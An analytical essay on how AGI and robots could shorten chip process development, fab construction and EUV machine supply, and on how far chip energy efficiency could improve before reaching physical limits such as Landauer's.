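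Even a simulator that predicts yield imperfectly can save time. If it can rule out seven of ten possible settings, engineers need to try only three on real wafers. AGI could also put many small variations on one wafer and learn more from each trial. With these methods, engineers would need fewer test wafers long before they could stop using them altogether.

### What AI has sped up so far

Fabs already use AI for some of this work. The most specific recent figures are from Nvidia (2026), which described how TSMC uses Nvidia's chips and software. Nvidia sells these products, so it has a reason to emphasise the best results.

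Nvidia reported a 20–50% improvement in cost-effectiveness or cycle time over ordinary processors for calculating mask patterns. If the calculation takes two weeks, this saves a week at most. Nvidia also reported an average 50-fold speed-up for simulating the chemistry of new materials. That lets researchers check many more candidates, but the promising ones still have to work on a wafer.

TSMC also uses machine learning to analyse hundreds of thousands of settings and measurements across thousands of process steps. Nvidia says this has significantly reduced variation between wafers, and that image-recognition models have become better at finding nanometre-sized defects. It gives no figures for these improvements or their effect on yield. TSMC is exploring a virtual fab called FabTwin for planning where machines go, but it doesn't predict yield.

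Yield learning may be getting faster. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports that two quarters before mass production, N2 had fewer defects per unit of area than TSMC's previous three generations had at the same stage, even though its transistors were a new type. It isn't clear how much AI contributed. TSMC was using all these tools when Wei estimated five to seven years, so the tools haven't yet shortened the whole process much.

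### How much time AGI could save

The largest time saving would probably come from shortening each round of experiments. Suppose a new process needs ten rounds, one after another, and each takes four months in the fab and two months of analysis and planning, for a total of five years. If AGI did the analysis and planning in a day or two, the total would fall to about 40 months. If the fab also rushed the test wafers through in two months, and better choices cut the number of rounds to eight, the total would fall to about 16 months. In real projects, rounds overlap and many trials use only part of the process, but similar savings seem possible.

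Forethought speculates that factories might eventually make chips in a day, and points out that fruit flies, including their brains, can double in number within days. The comparison suggests that much faster production is physically possible, but it is little evidence of how fast fabs will be in the 2030s. Finishing 70 layers in a day would leave about 20 minutes for each, including coating, baking, exposure, etching, cleaning and measurement.

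The estimates below assume that AGI arrives without capable robots and that fabs have the machines they need. Under these estimates, a process that AGI began developing in early 2030 would reach high-volume production between mid-2032 and mid-2034, instead of 2035 to 2037. AGI could improve processes already under development sooner. Some stages overlap, so the totals are not exact sums.

| Step | Usual time | Plausible with AGI (all judgement) |
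|---|---|---|
| **New design, existing process** | | |
| Making the masks | about 1 month (judgement) | 2 weeks |
| Processing the first wafers | 2–4 months | 2–6 weeks |
| Packaging and basic tests | about 1 month (judgement) | 2 weeks |
| Bring-up | at least 3 months (Jalapeño) | 1 month |
| Corrected version | 4–6 months (judgement) | 0–3 months |
| Reliability tests and production ramp | about 12 months (Jalapeño) | 3–6 months |
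| Tape-out to most of the output | about 24 months (Jalapeño) | 6–12 months |
| **New process** | | |
| Materials, transistors and process steps | 3–4 years (judgement) | 1.5–2.5 years |
| Raising the yield, with reliability tests | 1–2 years (judgement) | 6–12 months |
| Ramp to high volume | about 1 year (judgement) | 6–12 months |
| Whole process | 5–7 years (TSMC) | 2.5–4.5 years |
| **New kind of lithography machine** | | |
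| First shipments to mass production | about 4 years (EUV) | 2–3 years |

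## Could AI and robots build chip factories faster?

A better design or manufacturing process can improve only the chips that fabs have the capacity to make. AGI would raise demand for chips almost at once, but a leading-edge fab takes two to four years to build. Companies would therefore start by moving existing chips and fabs to more valuable work, and new fabs would add to the supply later.

### Why old chips would gain value

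Patel argues that Nvidia's H100 was worth more in early 2026 than three years before because AI companies had better models to run on it. GPT-5.4 uses fewer of its parameters (the stored numbers that make up a model) at a time than GPT-4 did, so the same chip can produce more text. The text is also more useful. He estimates that GPT-4's potential market was between a few billion and tens of billions of dollars, and that GPT-5.4's is probably over $100 billion.

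With AGI, buyers could afford to pay even more for chips. If one H100 could run an AI worker that produced $100,000 of value a year, the chip would earn about $11 an hour. The highest rent Patel reported was $2.40 an hour, so buyers could pay more than four times as much and still break even. AGI might need several chips per worker, which would lower the earnings per chip, and pay for such work would fall as AI workers became common.

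Even very old chips would be worth running for a while, except in data centres that had no spare power. Owners there would do better to replace them with new chips that do more work with the same electricity.

Most AI companies wouldn't pay the new price straight away. According to Patel, over 98% of the computing CoreWeave rents out is on contracts of more than three years. A company that signed such a contract before AGI would keep its old price, while its rivals competed for new chips and the few old ones whose contracts were ending.

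### Taking capacity from phones and older factories

Chipmakers could also move capacity from phone and personal computer chips to AI chips. This shift was well under way by 2026, when Nvidia was the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. Patel thinks there is little capacity left to take from phones and computers. There was still plenty in 2025, when the biggest AI chip companies used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor silicon, but much of it will probably have moved to AI by 2030. If AI already had 70% of the capacity by then, raising its share to 90% would provide 29% more AI chips.

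Outbidding a phone maker doesn't free up capacity immediately. TSMC tends to favour customers who commit early, and it prefers steady businesses to fast-growing ones. Patel says TSMC was keener to make Amazon's general-purpose Graviton processors than its Trainium AI chips. He also says that when Google asked for more TPU capacity in late 2025, TSMC could offer only about 5–10% more for 2026. AGI might lead TSMC to sell to the highest bidder, but wafers already being made into phone processors can't be turned into AI chips.

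Older 7 nm fabs are another possible source of AI chips. They look attractive on raw operation counts, because Blackwell has only about three times the computing power per square millimetre of the A100, a 7 nm chip, and engineers could reuse some of Blackwell's design improvements in a new 7 nm chip.

But these counts leave out the overhead of moving data between chips, which grows when a model has to run on a larger number of weaker chips. DeepSeek already split a model across 160 chips to serve its customers, according to Patel. Only some of the improvements that have sped up data movement since the A100 would work at 7 nm. Designers could join more pieces of silicon in one package, as Huawei has done with its Ascend chips, but companies using 3 nm can do the same.

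Suppose the old fabs made enough 7 nm chips to fill 100 gigawatts of data centres, and these chips did a fifth as much useful work per watt as the newest ones. They would provide as much computing as 20 gigawatts of new chips while using five times the electricity. That would add only about 10% to the 200 gigawatts a year that Patel thinks the EUV machines could support in 2030. The 7 nm chips would also need high-bandwidth memory from the same overstretched memory fabs.

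### Why a fab takes years to build

A leading fab costs $10–25 billion, most of which goes on its hundreds or thousands of machines. Builders must finish the structure before technicians can install the machines, and engineers then test each one before they start raising the yield.

Physics and chemistry account for some of the wait. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. Technicians have to run new equipment for weeks or months to expose faults that develop over time. An EUV machine takes four or five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation. But even if done one after another, these steps would take only about a year, and some can overlap. Much of the rest of the two to four years goes to construction work, deliveries, permits and crews waiting for each other to finish.

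Car factories show how much construction times can vary. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that Tesla went from breaking ground in Shanghai to trial production in eight months, while similar projects outside China typically take two years or more. Physical limits, such as how fast concrete sets, don't explain the difference. A fab is much harder to build than a car factory, but AGI could still save time by coordinating deliveries and finding design errors before construction begins. A reasonable guess is that it could cut the total time to 18 months or two years without robots, and to about a year with robots that work through the night.

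Terafab, a giant chip factory that Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla are building in Texas, will show how quickly a determined buyer can build before AGI. ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026) describes plans for 100 million square feet of manufacturing space, with chipmaking, packaging and testing under one roof. The $16.8 billion covers only the first phase. Total investment could reach $119 billion, according to Jin's August report, *Началось строительство гигантского Terafab* (2026). By late September, workers had poured the first concrete foundations (Jin, 2026, *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*).

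The equipment will be harder to get than the building. If SpaceX and Tesla spent the whole $16.8 billion on EUV machines, they could buy about 50. Musk has said he wants to make a million wafers a month, which Patel says no company does on a single process. At 20 EUV passes per wafer, the usual number at 3 nm, that would take about 400 machines, or more than six years of ASML's 2026 output. Faster construction lets a fab make its first chips sooner, but the supply of machines still limits how many fabs chipmakers can equip each year.

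### Why EUV machines are slow to multiply

An EUV machine has four main parts, each with its own suppliers. Cymer, which ASML owns, makes the light source in San Diego. The stage that holds the mask comes from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and the optics come from Europe.

The light source has become more complicated as ASML has raised its power. In the newest machines, the laser hits each droplet of tin three times instead of two, according to *ASML the printing press of the AI age* (2026), a podcast from the investment trust Scottish Mortgage. At 60,000 droplets a second, that makes 180,000 precisely aimed pulses.

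Each machine also has about 18 mirrors, by Patel's count. ASML's 65 machines in 2026 therefore need nearly 1,200 mirrors, and 110 machines a year would need about 2,000. At those volumes, much of the work is closer to a craft than to mass production. A small error in the curve or in one of the many thin layers can ruin a mirror.

The two stages move in opposite directions while the machine exposes a 26 by 33 mm rectangle, then shift to the next rectangle and repeat. They accelerate at about nine times the force of gravity, yet the finished layers have to line up to within about 3 nm. Each part has to be more accurate than that because the errors combine. Ten independent errors of 1 nm typically produce a total error of about 3.2 nm (the square root of ten), which would be too much.

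ASML builds each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart and flies it to the customer on several planes. Engineers then reassemble and retest it. According to Patel, the supply chain includes over ten thousand companies, and Zeiss probably has fewer than a thousand people working on the EUV optics. A new worker can't learn such a job from a manual. Similarly, TSMC sent American engineers for its Arizona fab to Taiwan for 12 to 18 months of hands-on training, according to *Silicon Leash*, a personal blog post by dnhkng.

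AGI could speed up that training by recording how experts find and correct faults, then watching trainees through a camera and explaining each mistake. But trainees would still need real mirrors to practise on, and Zeiss would still need more polishing and coating equipment. Some of that equipment comes from specialised suppliers with the same problem.

Getting more out of existing machines would probably be quicker. Chipmakers might have about 755 of ASML's EUV machines in use at the end of 2030, and ASML might be making 110 a year. Making all 755 machines 15% faster would add as much capacity as a full year of deliveries. So would redesigning chips to need 17 EUV passes instead of 20. AGI could help with both by improving the machines' software, predicting breakdowns and finding layouts that are easier to print, although more powerful light sources would still need new parts.

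### A Samsung engineer's estimate

An engineer who builds AI tools for a Samsung fab in the United States estimates that AGI able to do all digital white-collar work at ten times human speed would raise the growth rate of chipmaking capacity by 20–30% over the next two or three years. Without AGI, the world's capacity would grow by 7% a year, and capacity for advanced chips (7 nm or finer) by 14%, according to a projection from the industry association SEMI. With AGI, those rates would rise to 8.4–9.1% and 16.8–18.2%. The engineer doesn't expect adding capable humanoid robots to raise them further.

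The effect would be small at first. After three years, advanced capacity would be 48% larger at 14% annual growth and 59–65% larger at the growth rates with AGI.

The engineer expects AGI to take over planning, process engineering and defect analysis. Growth would still depend on how quickly ASML's suppliers could expand, how many test wafers a fab had to run before its yield was high enough, and how long construction and equipment tests took.

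The engineer thinks robots would add little because leading fabs already move and process wafers automatically. People mostly maintain and repair the machines. A robot that confused two similar seals could cause enormous losses, so fabs would want months of evidence that it was more reliable than a person. The industry may be short of tens of thousands of technicians by 2030, but some entry-level courses take only eight to ten weeks, and a full qualification takes about two years. AGI could also improve the training.

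This is a good argument that robots won't raise production much at a fab that is already running. It is weaker when applied to robots that build new fabs or make parts for new machines, where extra labor could raise production most.

The engineer is 70–80% confident in the account of today's bottlenecks, but much less sure what AGI could do, and describes the 20–30% figure as a guess based on experience and reading. Several developments would change the engineer's mind:

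- a simulator that predicted yield without physical wafers
- ASML going from about 65 to more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years
- faster physical processes, such as concrete that reached full strength in hours
- a new way of printing fine patterns that manufacturers could expand quickly
- past cases in which automation had removed the need for repeated physical trials in a complex industry

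The estimate gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in some places and 65 a year in others. ASML's plans support the yearly figure. At the quarterly rate, ASML would already be making about 260 a year and would have passed the engineer's second test.

The 14% baseline also looks low for the next few years. If ASML carries out its plans for 2026 to 2028, the number of EUV machines in use will grow by about 25% a year without any help from AGI. The number of machines is an imperfect measure of capacity, because newer chips may need more EUV passes and some advanced chips need none. If ASML's output stopped rising, though, growth could fall to around 15% a year by 2030, close to the engineer's baseline.

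The table shows how much faster the fleet would grow if ASML expanded after 2030. It starts with 755 machines at the end of that year and assumes that none retire. The cases are illustrations, not forecasts.

| ASML's output after 2030 | Machines made, 2031–2033 | Machines in use, end of 2033 | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 110 a year | 330 | 1,085 | 13% |
| 155 in 2031, then 200 a year | 555 | 1,310 | 20% |
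| Grows by 30% a year | 571 | 1,326 | 21% |
| Doubles every year | 1,540 | 2,295 | 45% |

In the second case, ASML roughly meets the engineer's test, but the fleet grows by only 20% a year because it is already large. Doubling it in one year would take about 755 new machines, nearly seven times ASML's output in 2030. Faster machines would speed up capacity growth in every case. If the number of wafers each machine processes rose by 10% a year, capacity in the second case would grow by 32% a year instead of 20%.

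### How much of the limit is caution?

Suppliers could have expanded more than they did before 2026. Patel says many of them had lived through booms and slumps and didn't believe AI demand would last. They kept telling SemiAnalysis that its forecasts were too high, even after earlier ones had come true.

This caution builds up along the supply chain. An AI company asks for a certain number of chips, Nvidia plans for slightly fewer, and Nvidia's suppliers plan for fewer still. If four companies in a row each prepare for 90% of what their customer wants, the last one prepares for only 66% of the original demand. In a related explanation, Employ America, a policy research group, attributed the pandemic chip shortage to two decades of weakening investment by chipmakers, which left the industry with too little capacity when demand surged.

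Money alone shouldn't be an obstacle to making more EUV machines. The machines needed to make enough chips for a one-gigawatt data centre each year cost only about 2.4% as much as the data centre. Over ten years they would supply ten such data centres, so doubling the machines' price would raise the total cost by about 0.24%.

ASML has raised its prices fairly slowly. Patel says an EUV machine cost about $150 million at first and will cost about $400 million by 2028, but will also be much faster and more accurate. After AGI, buyers would have a strong reason to pay more for faster expansion. Charging an extra $300 million for each of 110 machines a year would raise $33 billion annually. Suppliers could use that money to build new plants without risking bankruptcy if demand later fell.

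ASML's decision in 2026 to expand faster than Patel had expected suggests that confidence in demand affects how fast suppliers expand. But even the new plans take about two years to carry out. If AGI arrived in 2030 and removed all doubt about demand, suppliers could order much larger plants that year, but those plants would probably add few machines before 2032. Investors who expected AGI could save that time by paying for the plants in advance.

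Wars show how fast production can grow when governments put it ahead of cost. Denain and Rivière compared output growth before and after several sudden increases in demand. A multiplier of 2 in the table means production doubled every year.

| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
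| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |

In the cases they consider most comparable to robots, the shock made the yearly multiplier 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. If ASML were already growing by 30% a year and the same happened to it, its output would grow by 82% to 186% a year, roughly as fast as in the last row of the earlier table or faster.

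That is probably too optimistic. Car makers could convert their plants to make tanks, but no large industry has plants that could switch to making EUV mirrors. Synthetic rubber is a closer comparison, because the United States had to build nearly the whole industry from scratch, which took four years even with government money and wartime urgency.

### Could production grow on itself?

Robots could remove the limit on labor if they could build more robots. They would mine materials, make machine parts and build factories, including robot factories and fabs. Chips from those fabs would run more AI to control more robots. Forethought calls this the chip production feedback loop and gives it about an 80% chance of being strong enough for progress to keep accelerating, compared with 65% for the loop based on better chip technology.

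The higher figure reflects that doubling both robots and factories can roughly double output, whereas doubling the number of researchers may not double discoveries. If the robots also improve, output more than doubles. Scarce materials could weaken the loop, although in the past new technology has more than made up for them. Forethought's estimate leaves out regulation and conflict, and the loop would start slowly because each new fab takes years to build.

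Economists have studied the same idea for the whole economy. In a review of the research, Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that machines able to copy themselves would dramatically raise growth even if AI did no research. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast that growth could be, using government tables of what each American industry buys from every other. Such tables follow a simple balance:

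output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out machines + new machines + consumption

Suppose $1 million of machinery makes $1 million of goods a year, of which $400,000 go back into production as materials and $100,000 replace worn-out machines. If people consume nothing, the remaining $500,000 can become new machinery, so the stock grows by 50% a year and doubles in about 21 months. Today the extra machines would be pointless because nobody would be available to operate them. Robots would solve this, and a $30,000 robot that worked day and night in place of workers paid $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks.

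Binder calculates that a fully automated economy of about 400 industries could double its output roughly every year with 2017 technology. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) estimates a doubling time of nine months to 1.2 years, depending on how many hours the factories run. This estimate allows for costlier mining, six-month delays for buildings and one-month delays for equipment. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lets producers choose cheaper methods and equipment, which shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months.

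The first doubling would take longer, because today's economy makes too few of the machines needed for growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates that energy production would take about four years to double after full automation, and about two more to double again. Dismantling old factories and equipment for reuse would save a few months at most.

These calculations are much less informative about chips than about the economy as a whole. The tables are from 2017, about three years before chipmakers began mass production with EUV. They also group very different products together, so a shortage of EUV mirrors wouldn't show up in them. Readers of Part 1 argued that advanced chips could become the bottleneck even if the rest of industry doubled quickly. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the machinery an automated economy needs, and that building more factories at once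 can offset a longer wait for each one. But he hadn't studied the chip industry in detail, and accepted that the tables could miss a bottleneck.

Binder's economy doesn't need many chips, either. His central assumption is that one server with eight AI chips can do the work of more than a hundred people. Steel, machinery and robots could therefore double every year while the supply of advanced chips grew much more slowly. The chip industry would double that quickly only if robots could also expand its most specialised suppliers. A more general objection is that Binder's analysis shows fast growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This objection appears in a note introducing a repost of Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder.

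It is also unclear how soon there would be enough robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They consider a scenario in which demand surges at the end of 2027 because robots have suddenly become able to do most manual work. Three years later, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. The main shortage would be of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. In 2025 the world made enough of these for about 500,000 humanoids. The estimates assume that people expand production without help from AGI or the robots.

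Others expect much faster growth. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, puts the cost of a humanoid at about $100,000 and suggests that it might fall by 20% each time production doubles, reaching about $11,000 after ten doublings. In *Once robots can do physical jobs*, a version of the same argument, he estimates that converted car factories might be making a billion robots a year in under five years. A comment on Todd's post suggests that reaching that rate could take only about a year after AI became far more capable than people. But a speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* says that humanoid robots are nowhere close to what would be needed, and that even after they worked, factories and regulatory approval would take years.

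If 10,000 robots could build a fab in a year, a million robots could build 100 fabs at once. That is far more than ASML could equip, so the chip industry wouldn't need a billion robots. Chip production would depend more on whether robots could do the most delicate work, such as coating mirrors and aligning stages. Much of that work already depends on machines, but specialists have to measure the results and decide what to correct. AGI could take over those decisions once it had learned from enough real parts.

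If capable robots arrived with AGI in 2030, manufacturers might spend most of 2030 and 2031 building robot factories. Large numbers of robots could then start expanding the mirror and light-source plants in 2032, and the extra EUV machines might reach fabs in 2033 or 2034. Growth in chip production probably wouldn't become self-reinforcing before then, although existing suppliers could expand in the meantime.

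### Power and permits

If production did grow rapidly, electricity would become a problem. Suppose the industry made 200 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030 and doubled its output every year. The chips made in 2033 alone would need 1,600 gigawatts, though owners could free some of that power by switching off older chips. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* finds that energy is the tightest bottleneck in an automated economy using current technology. More efficient chips would provide more computing per watt, but they wouldn't reduce the demand for electricity if buyers still wanted every chip they could get.

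Permits could delay power stations, mines and fabs. Binder argues that regulation would slow an automated economy but probably not stop it, because investors could build in places with looser rules. Building elsewhere would help chip production less while only two sites in Germany can make the EUV optics. A planning dispute at either site could delay fabs worldwide.

Local residents may also object to a plant that competes with them for water and power. Terafab plans to take its water from a reservoir instead of local groundwater, according to ABC News. AGI could design a plant that uses less water and could prepare the permit application in a day, but residents and officials would still decide whether to accept the plant.

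## How far could chips improve before physics stops them?

The value of AGI to the chip industry depends partly on how close chips are to their physical limits, because faster research helps little once there is nothing left to improve. The most useful measure is how many operations a chip performs per joule, the energy a one-watt device uses in a second. Power supplies and cooling limit how much energy a data centre can use, and the price of computing has to cover the energy it uses. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that running an H100 for five years costs about $3,000, a tenth of its purchase price. If the chip were free but used the same amount of energy, the total cost of buying and running it would fall only 11-fold.

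### Where the energy goes

Switching a transistor on means putting electric charge on its gate, and switching it off means draining that charge away. Each full cycle turns this much energy into heat:

energy = C × V²

C is the capacitance, or how much charge the gate holds per volt, and V is the supply voltage. Switching a state-of-the-art transistor once takes 30 to 50 attojoules (billionths of a billionth of a joule), according to calculations in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026). A digital circuit needs thousands of these switching events to multiply two numbers and add the result to a total.

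Wires hold charge too, so the same formula applies to them. They use roughly as much energy as the transistors. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 1,000 attojoules), according to Ho and colleagues.

The rest is leakage, the small current that flows through a transistor even when it is off. In the early 2000s, engineers expected leakage to become the largest use of power in a processor. New transistor shapes prevented this by giving the gate better control of the current. Ho and colleagues calculate that leakage in a chip with as many transistors as the H100 could be as low as a hundredth of a watt, and they leave it out of their model.

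Measurements suggest that estimates of how far chips could improve shouldn't ignore static power, which a chip uses whether or not it is working. *AMMA* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of AI chip, examined an H100 while it handled a long text for a single user. The chip used only 5% of its arithmetic capacity but drew 693 watts, almost its maximum. Memory took just under 200 watts, moving and controlling data within the chip took about 370, and the remaining 125 were static power. Some of that may not be leakage, but designers would still have to reduce it. If they cut all the other power use to zero, the H100 would become only 5.6 times more efficient.

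The same measurement shows how much designers could gain without better transistors. A chip that draws full power while using 5% of its arithmetic capacity uses about 20 times as much energy per useful operation as its peak rating implies. Designers can reduce this waste by keeping data close to the arithmetic units. According to *TokenJoule* (2026), reading from a modern GPU's main memory takes about three times as much energy as reading from the cache its cores share, and eight times as much as reading from memory inside a core. But larger on-chip memories significantly increase static energy use, according to *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025).

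Rubin, Nvidia's latest chip, gains efficiency mainly from faster memory and better links between chips. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) finds that its peak operations per joule aren't clearly higher than Blackwell's, because Rubin draws about twice as much power.

### Why the voltage won't go down

Lowering the voltage would save the most energy, because the energy of each switch depends on the square of the voltage. Going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.5 would halve that energy, and going to 0.2 would cut it 12-fold.

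The way a transistor turns off limits how low its operating voltage can go. Its gate raises an energy barrier that holds electrons back, but heat always gives some electrons enough energy to cross. In an ordinary transistor at room temperature, the gate voltage has to fall by at least 60 millivolts to reduce the current tenfold, whatever the transistor's material or shape. Reducing the current 100,000-fold therefore takes at least 300 millivolts, and the transistor needs additional voltage to switch on quickly.

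Circuits can run at lower voltages, but they become slow. Below about 0.2 volts, each operation takes so long that the extra leakage outweighs the energy saved on switching. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.5 volts for the practical minimum, while the industry expected 0.6 volts in the long run in its 2022 roadmap.

Smaller transistors and shorter wires also save energy, because they hold less charge. The same roadmap expected the spacing between gates to shrink only from 48 nm in 3 nm processes to 38 nm by 2037. The ultimate limit is much further away. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argues that shrinking will probably stop by the time a transistor's key dimensions reach 0.7 nm, little more than the width of the repeating unit in a silicon crystal.

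### How much better could ordinary chips get?

Ho and colleagues combined these limits into an estimate for CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's processors. They added the energy of the transistors to that of the wires:

energy per operation = N × Q + N × c × L × V²

N is the number of transistors that switch, and Q is the energy each one uses. The model assumes one wire per switch, with length L and capacitance c per metre. The table compares rough current values with the ranges considered possible for a chip designed purely for efficiency.

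| Quantity | Today | Possible at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 30–50 attojoules | 0.03–1 attojoule |
| Switches per operation | thousands | 30–3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 200 picofarads | 20–200 picofarads |
| Wire length per switch | about 240 nm | 12.5–190 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.7 volts | 0.1–0.6 volts |

At the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, the transistors would use about 52 attojoules per operation and the wires about 55. A breakthrough in only one of them would therefore about double efficiency at most.

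Ho and colleagues drew thousands of random combinations from these ranges. Their central estimate of the limit was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the H100's efficiency, but the true limit could be anywhere from about 40 to 1,000 times.

Chips have become more efficient since then, but most of the room for improvement remains. Blackwell does about 2 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, which is 145 times below the estimated limit for such operations. If efficiency keeps improving at its recent rate, chips in 2030 will still be roughly 30 to 70 times below the limit. If AGI then made chips five times more efficient each year, they would reach the limit in two or three years, though progress would probably slow before then.

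### Landauer's limit

A more basic limit applies to any computer that erases information, whatever it is made of. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat.

To see why, imagine a box containing one gas molecule, with a partition in the middle. The molecule's position stores a bit, which is 0 in the left half and 1 in the right. Erasing the bit means putting the molecule in the left half without knowing where it started. A machine could do this by removing the partition and slowly pushing in a piston from the right until the molecule had only half the space.

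A single molecule at temperature T in a space of volume v exerts a pressure of kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Adding up the work as the piston halves the space from v₀ to v₀/2 gives:

work = ∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln 2

The molecule's own energy depends only on its temperature, which hasn't changed, so all of this work must leave the box as heat. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

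Other ways of storing a bit have the same limit. Erasure turns two possible states into one, which lowers the entropy of the bit by k ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much. A machine can reach the limit only by working very slowly, as *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) points out. Pushing the piston quickly would take more work.

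Jalapeño is a good chip to compare with this limit. Shan and colleagues give its second version a peak speed of 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second at 700 watts:

700 / (13.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation

That is about 18 million times Landauer's limit for one bit, but chips could improve by far less than this gap suggests.

One reason is that an operation erases more than one bit. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping an 8-bit answer discards at least eight bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes ten, to include some intermediate steps. Real circuits discard far more, because every transistor that switches throws away its charge.

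Another reason is noise. Random thermal motion can flip a bit with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. At Landauer's limit, that probability is one half, so the bit would be useless. A chip with 100 billion transistors that each switch a billion times a second would need an E of at least 63 kT to average less than one error a year. Mamaluy and colleagues use 100 kT, about 0.4 attojoules, as the practical minimum for reliable digital logic.

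| Assumption | Joules per operation | Room above Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| One bit erased at Landauer's limit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 18 million times |
| Ten bits erased at Landauer's limit | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.8 million times |
| 30 switches at 100 kT each | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4,200 times |
| 300 switches at 100 kT each | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 420 times |
| Ho and colleagues' estimate, with wires | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 250 times |

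Forethought takes Ho and colleagues' figure of about two orders of magnitude as the limit to improvement within the current paradigm. Beyond that paradigm, chips approaching Landauer's limit might be about six orders of magnitude better than today's, but this estimate leaves no margin for noise. Requiring 100 kT for each erased bit would reduce the possible improvement to about four orders of magnitude. AI could need a smaller margin than most software, because neural networks can tolerate some errors.

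The human brain suggests that large gains over today's chips are possible. It runs on about 20 watts, and Sharma estimates that it does 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 3 to 260 times as many as Jalapeño at its peak. But researchers don't agree on what counts as an operation in a brain, so the estimate is weak evidence about where the limit is.

### What could replace today's chips?

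Going beyond the 200-fold limit would require a different kind of computer. Some of the candidates would also help ordinary chips get closer to that limit.

**Stacked logic** puts layers of circuits on top of each other so that data has less far to travel. At 0.7 volts, sending a bit one centimetre across a chip takes about one picojoule. Sending it 50 micrometres to the layer above would take about 1/200 as much energy if the vertical wire had the same capacitance per metre. Manufacturers already stack memory on processors, but stacking processors on each other is harder because of the heat. Jalapeño's processor gives off roughly 80 watts per square centimetre, so a stack of ten would have to shed roughly 800 watts through each square centimetre.

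Existing fabs could make the layers and then bond them together. Building a second layer of transistors directly on the first would shorten the wires further, but it needs new low-temperature steps that don't damage the layer below. In their March 2026 roadmap, Chen and colleagues expect more use of 3D packaging within two to five years and the densest forms of stacking in six to ten.

**Computing in memory** does the arithmetic where the numbers are stored. In the analog version, a grid of memory cells holds a model's parameters as electrical conductances. The chip applies a voltage to each row, and every cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance. The currents add up in each column:

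I_j = Σ V_i × G_ij

V_i is the voltage on row i, G_ij is the conductance of the cell where row i meets column j, and I_j is the current from column j. The grid multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers in one step, without using thousands of switches for each multiplication.

Small chips of this kind already have some of the best energy efficiency and computing density available, according to Chen and colleagues, but scaling them up to large models remains difficult. The stored values drift, noise makes the answers less accurate, and converting the results back into digital numbers uses energy.

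Mamaluy and colleagues propose a cell with two transistors and a capacitor, with a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation. They describe this as 100 to 10,000 times better than today's systems. Jalapeño's peak figure is already 52 femtojoules, excluding cooling and time spent waiting for data, so even the best end of their range would be only a 50-fold improvement on that peak. Silicon fabs could probably make such cells, but engineers would have to redesign the transistors to give smoothly varying currents instead of just switching on and off. Versions that use new memory materials would need more equipment.

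**Optical computing** uses light instead of electric current. Its most practical use is carrying data, because the energy needed to send a signal through a fibre hardly depends on distance. Data centres already use fibre between racks, and manufacturers are trying to bring it closer to the processor. Light can also do arithmetic. One device multiplies two numbers by representing the first as the brightness of a beam and dimming the beam by a factor set by the second. A detector then adds up several beams.

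An optical processor's results usually have to become electrical signals again before the chip can store them, and each conversion takes energy. Optical parts are also micrometres across, much larger than transistors. But older fabs can make many of them without EUV machines, which would help if those machines were the main bottleneck. The lasers need other materials and often a separate production line. Chen and colleagues estimate that optical links within chips and optical processors are both six to ten years away.

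**Superconducting computing** uses metals that carry current without resistance when they are very cold. Its switches, called Josephson junctions, typically use about 0.2 attojoules each, less than a hundredth as much as a transistor. But they have to stay at around 4 kelvins, and even a perfect refrigerator would need 74 joules of work to move each joule of heat from that temperature to a room at 300 kelvins. With cooling included, a switch would use about 15 attojoules, only two or three times less than a transistor, and real refrigerators need several times more work than perfect ones.

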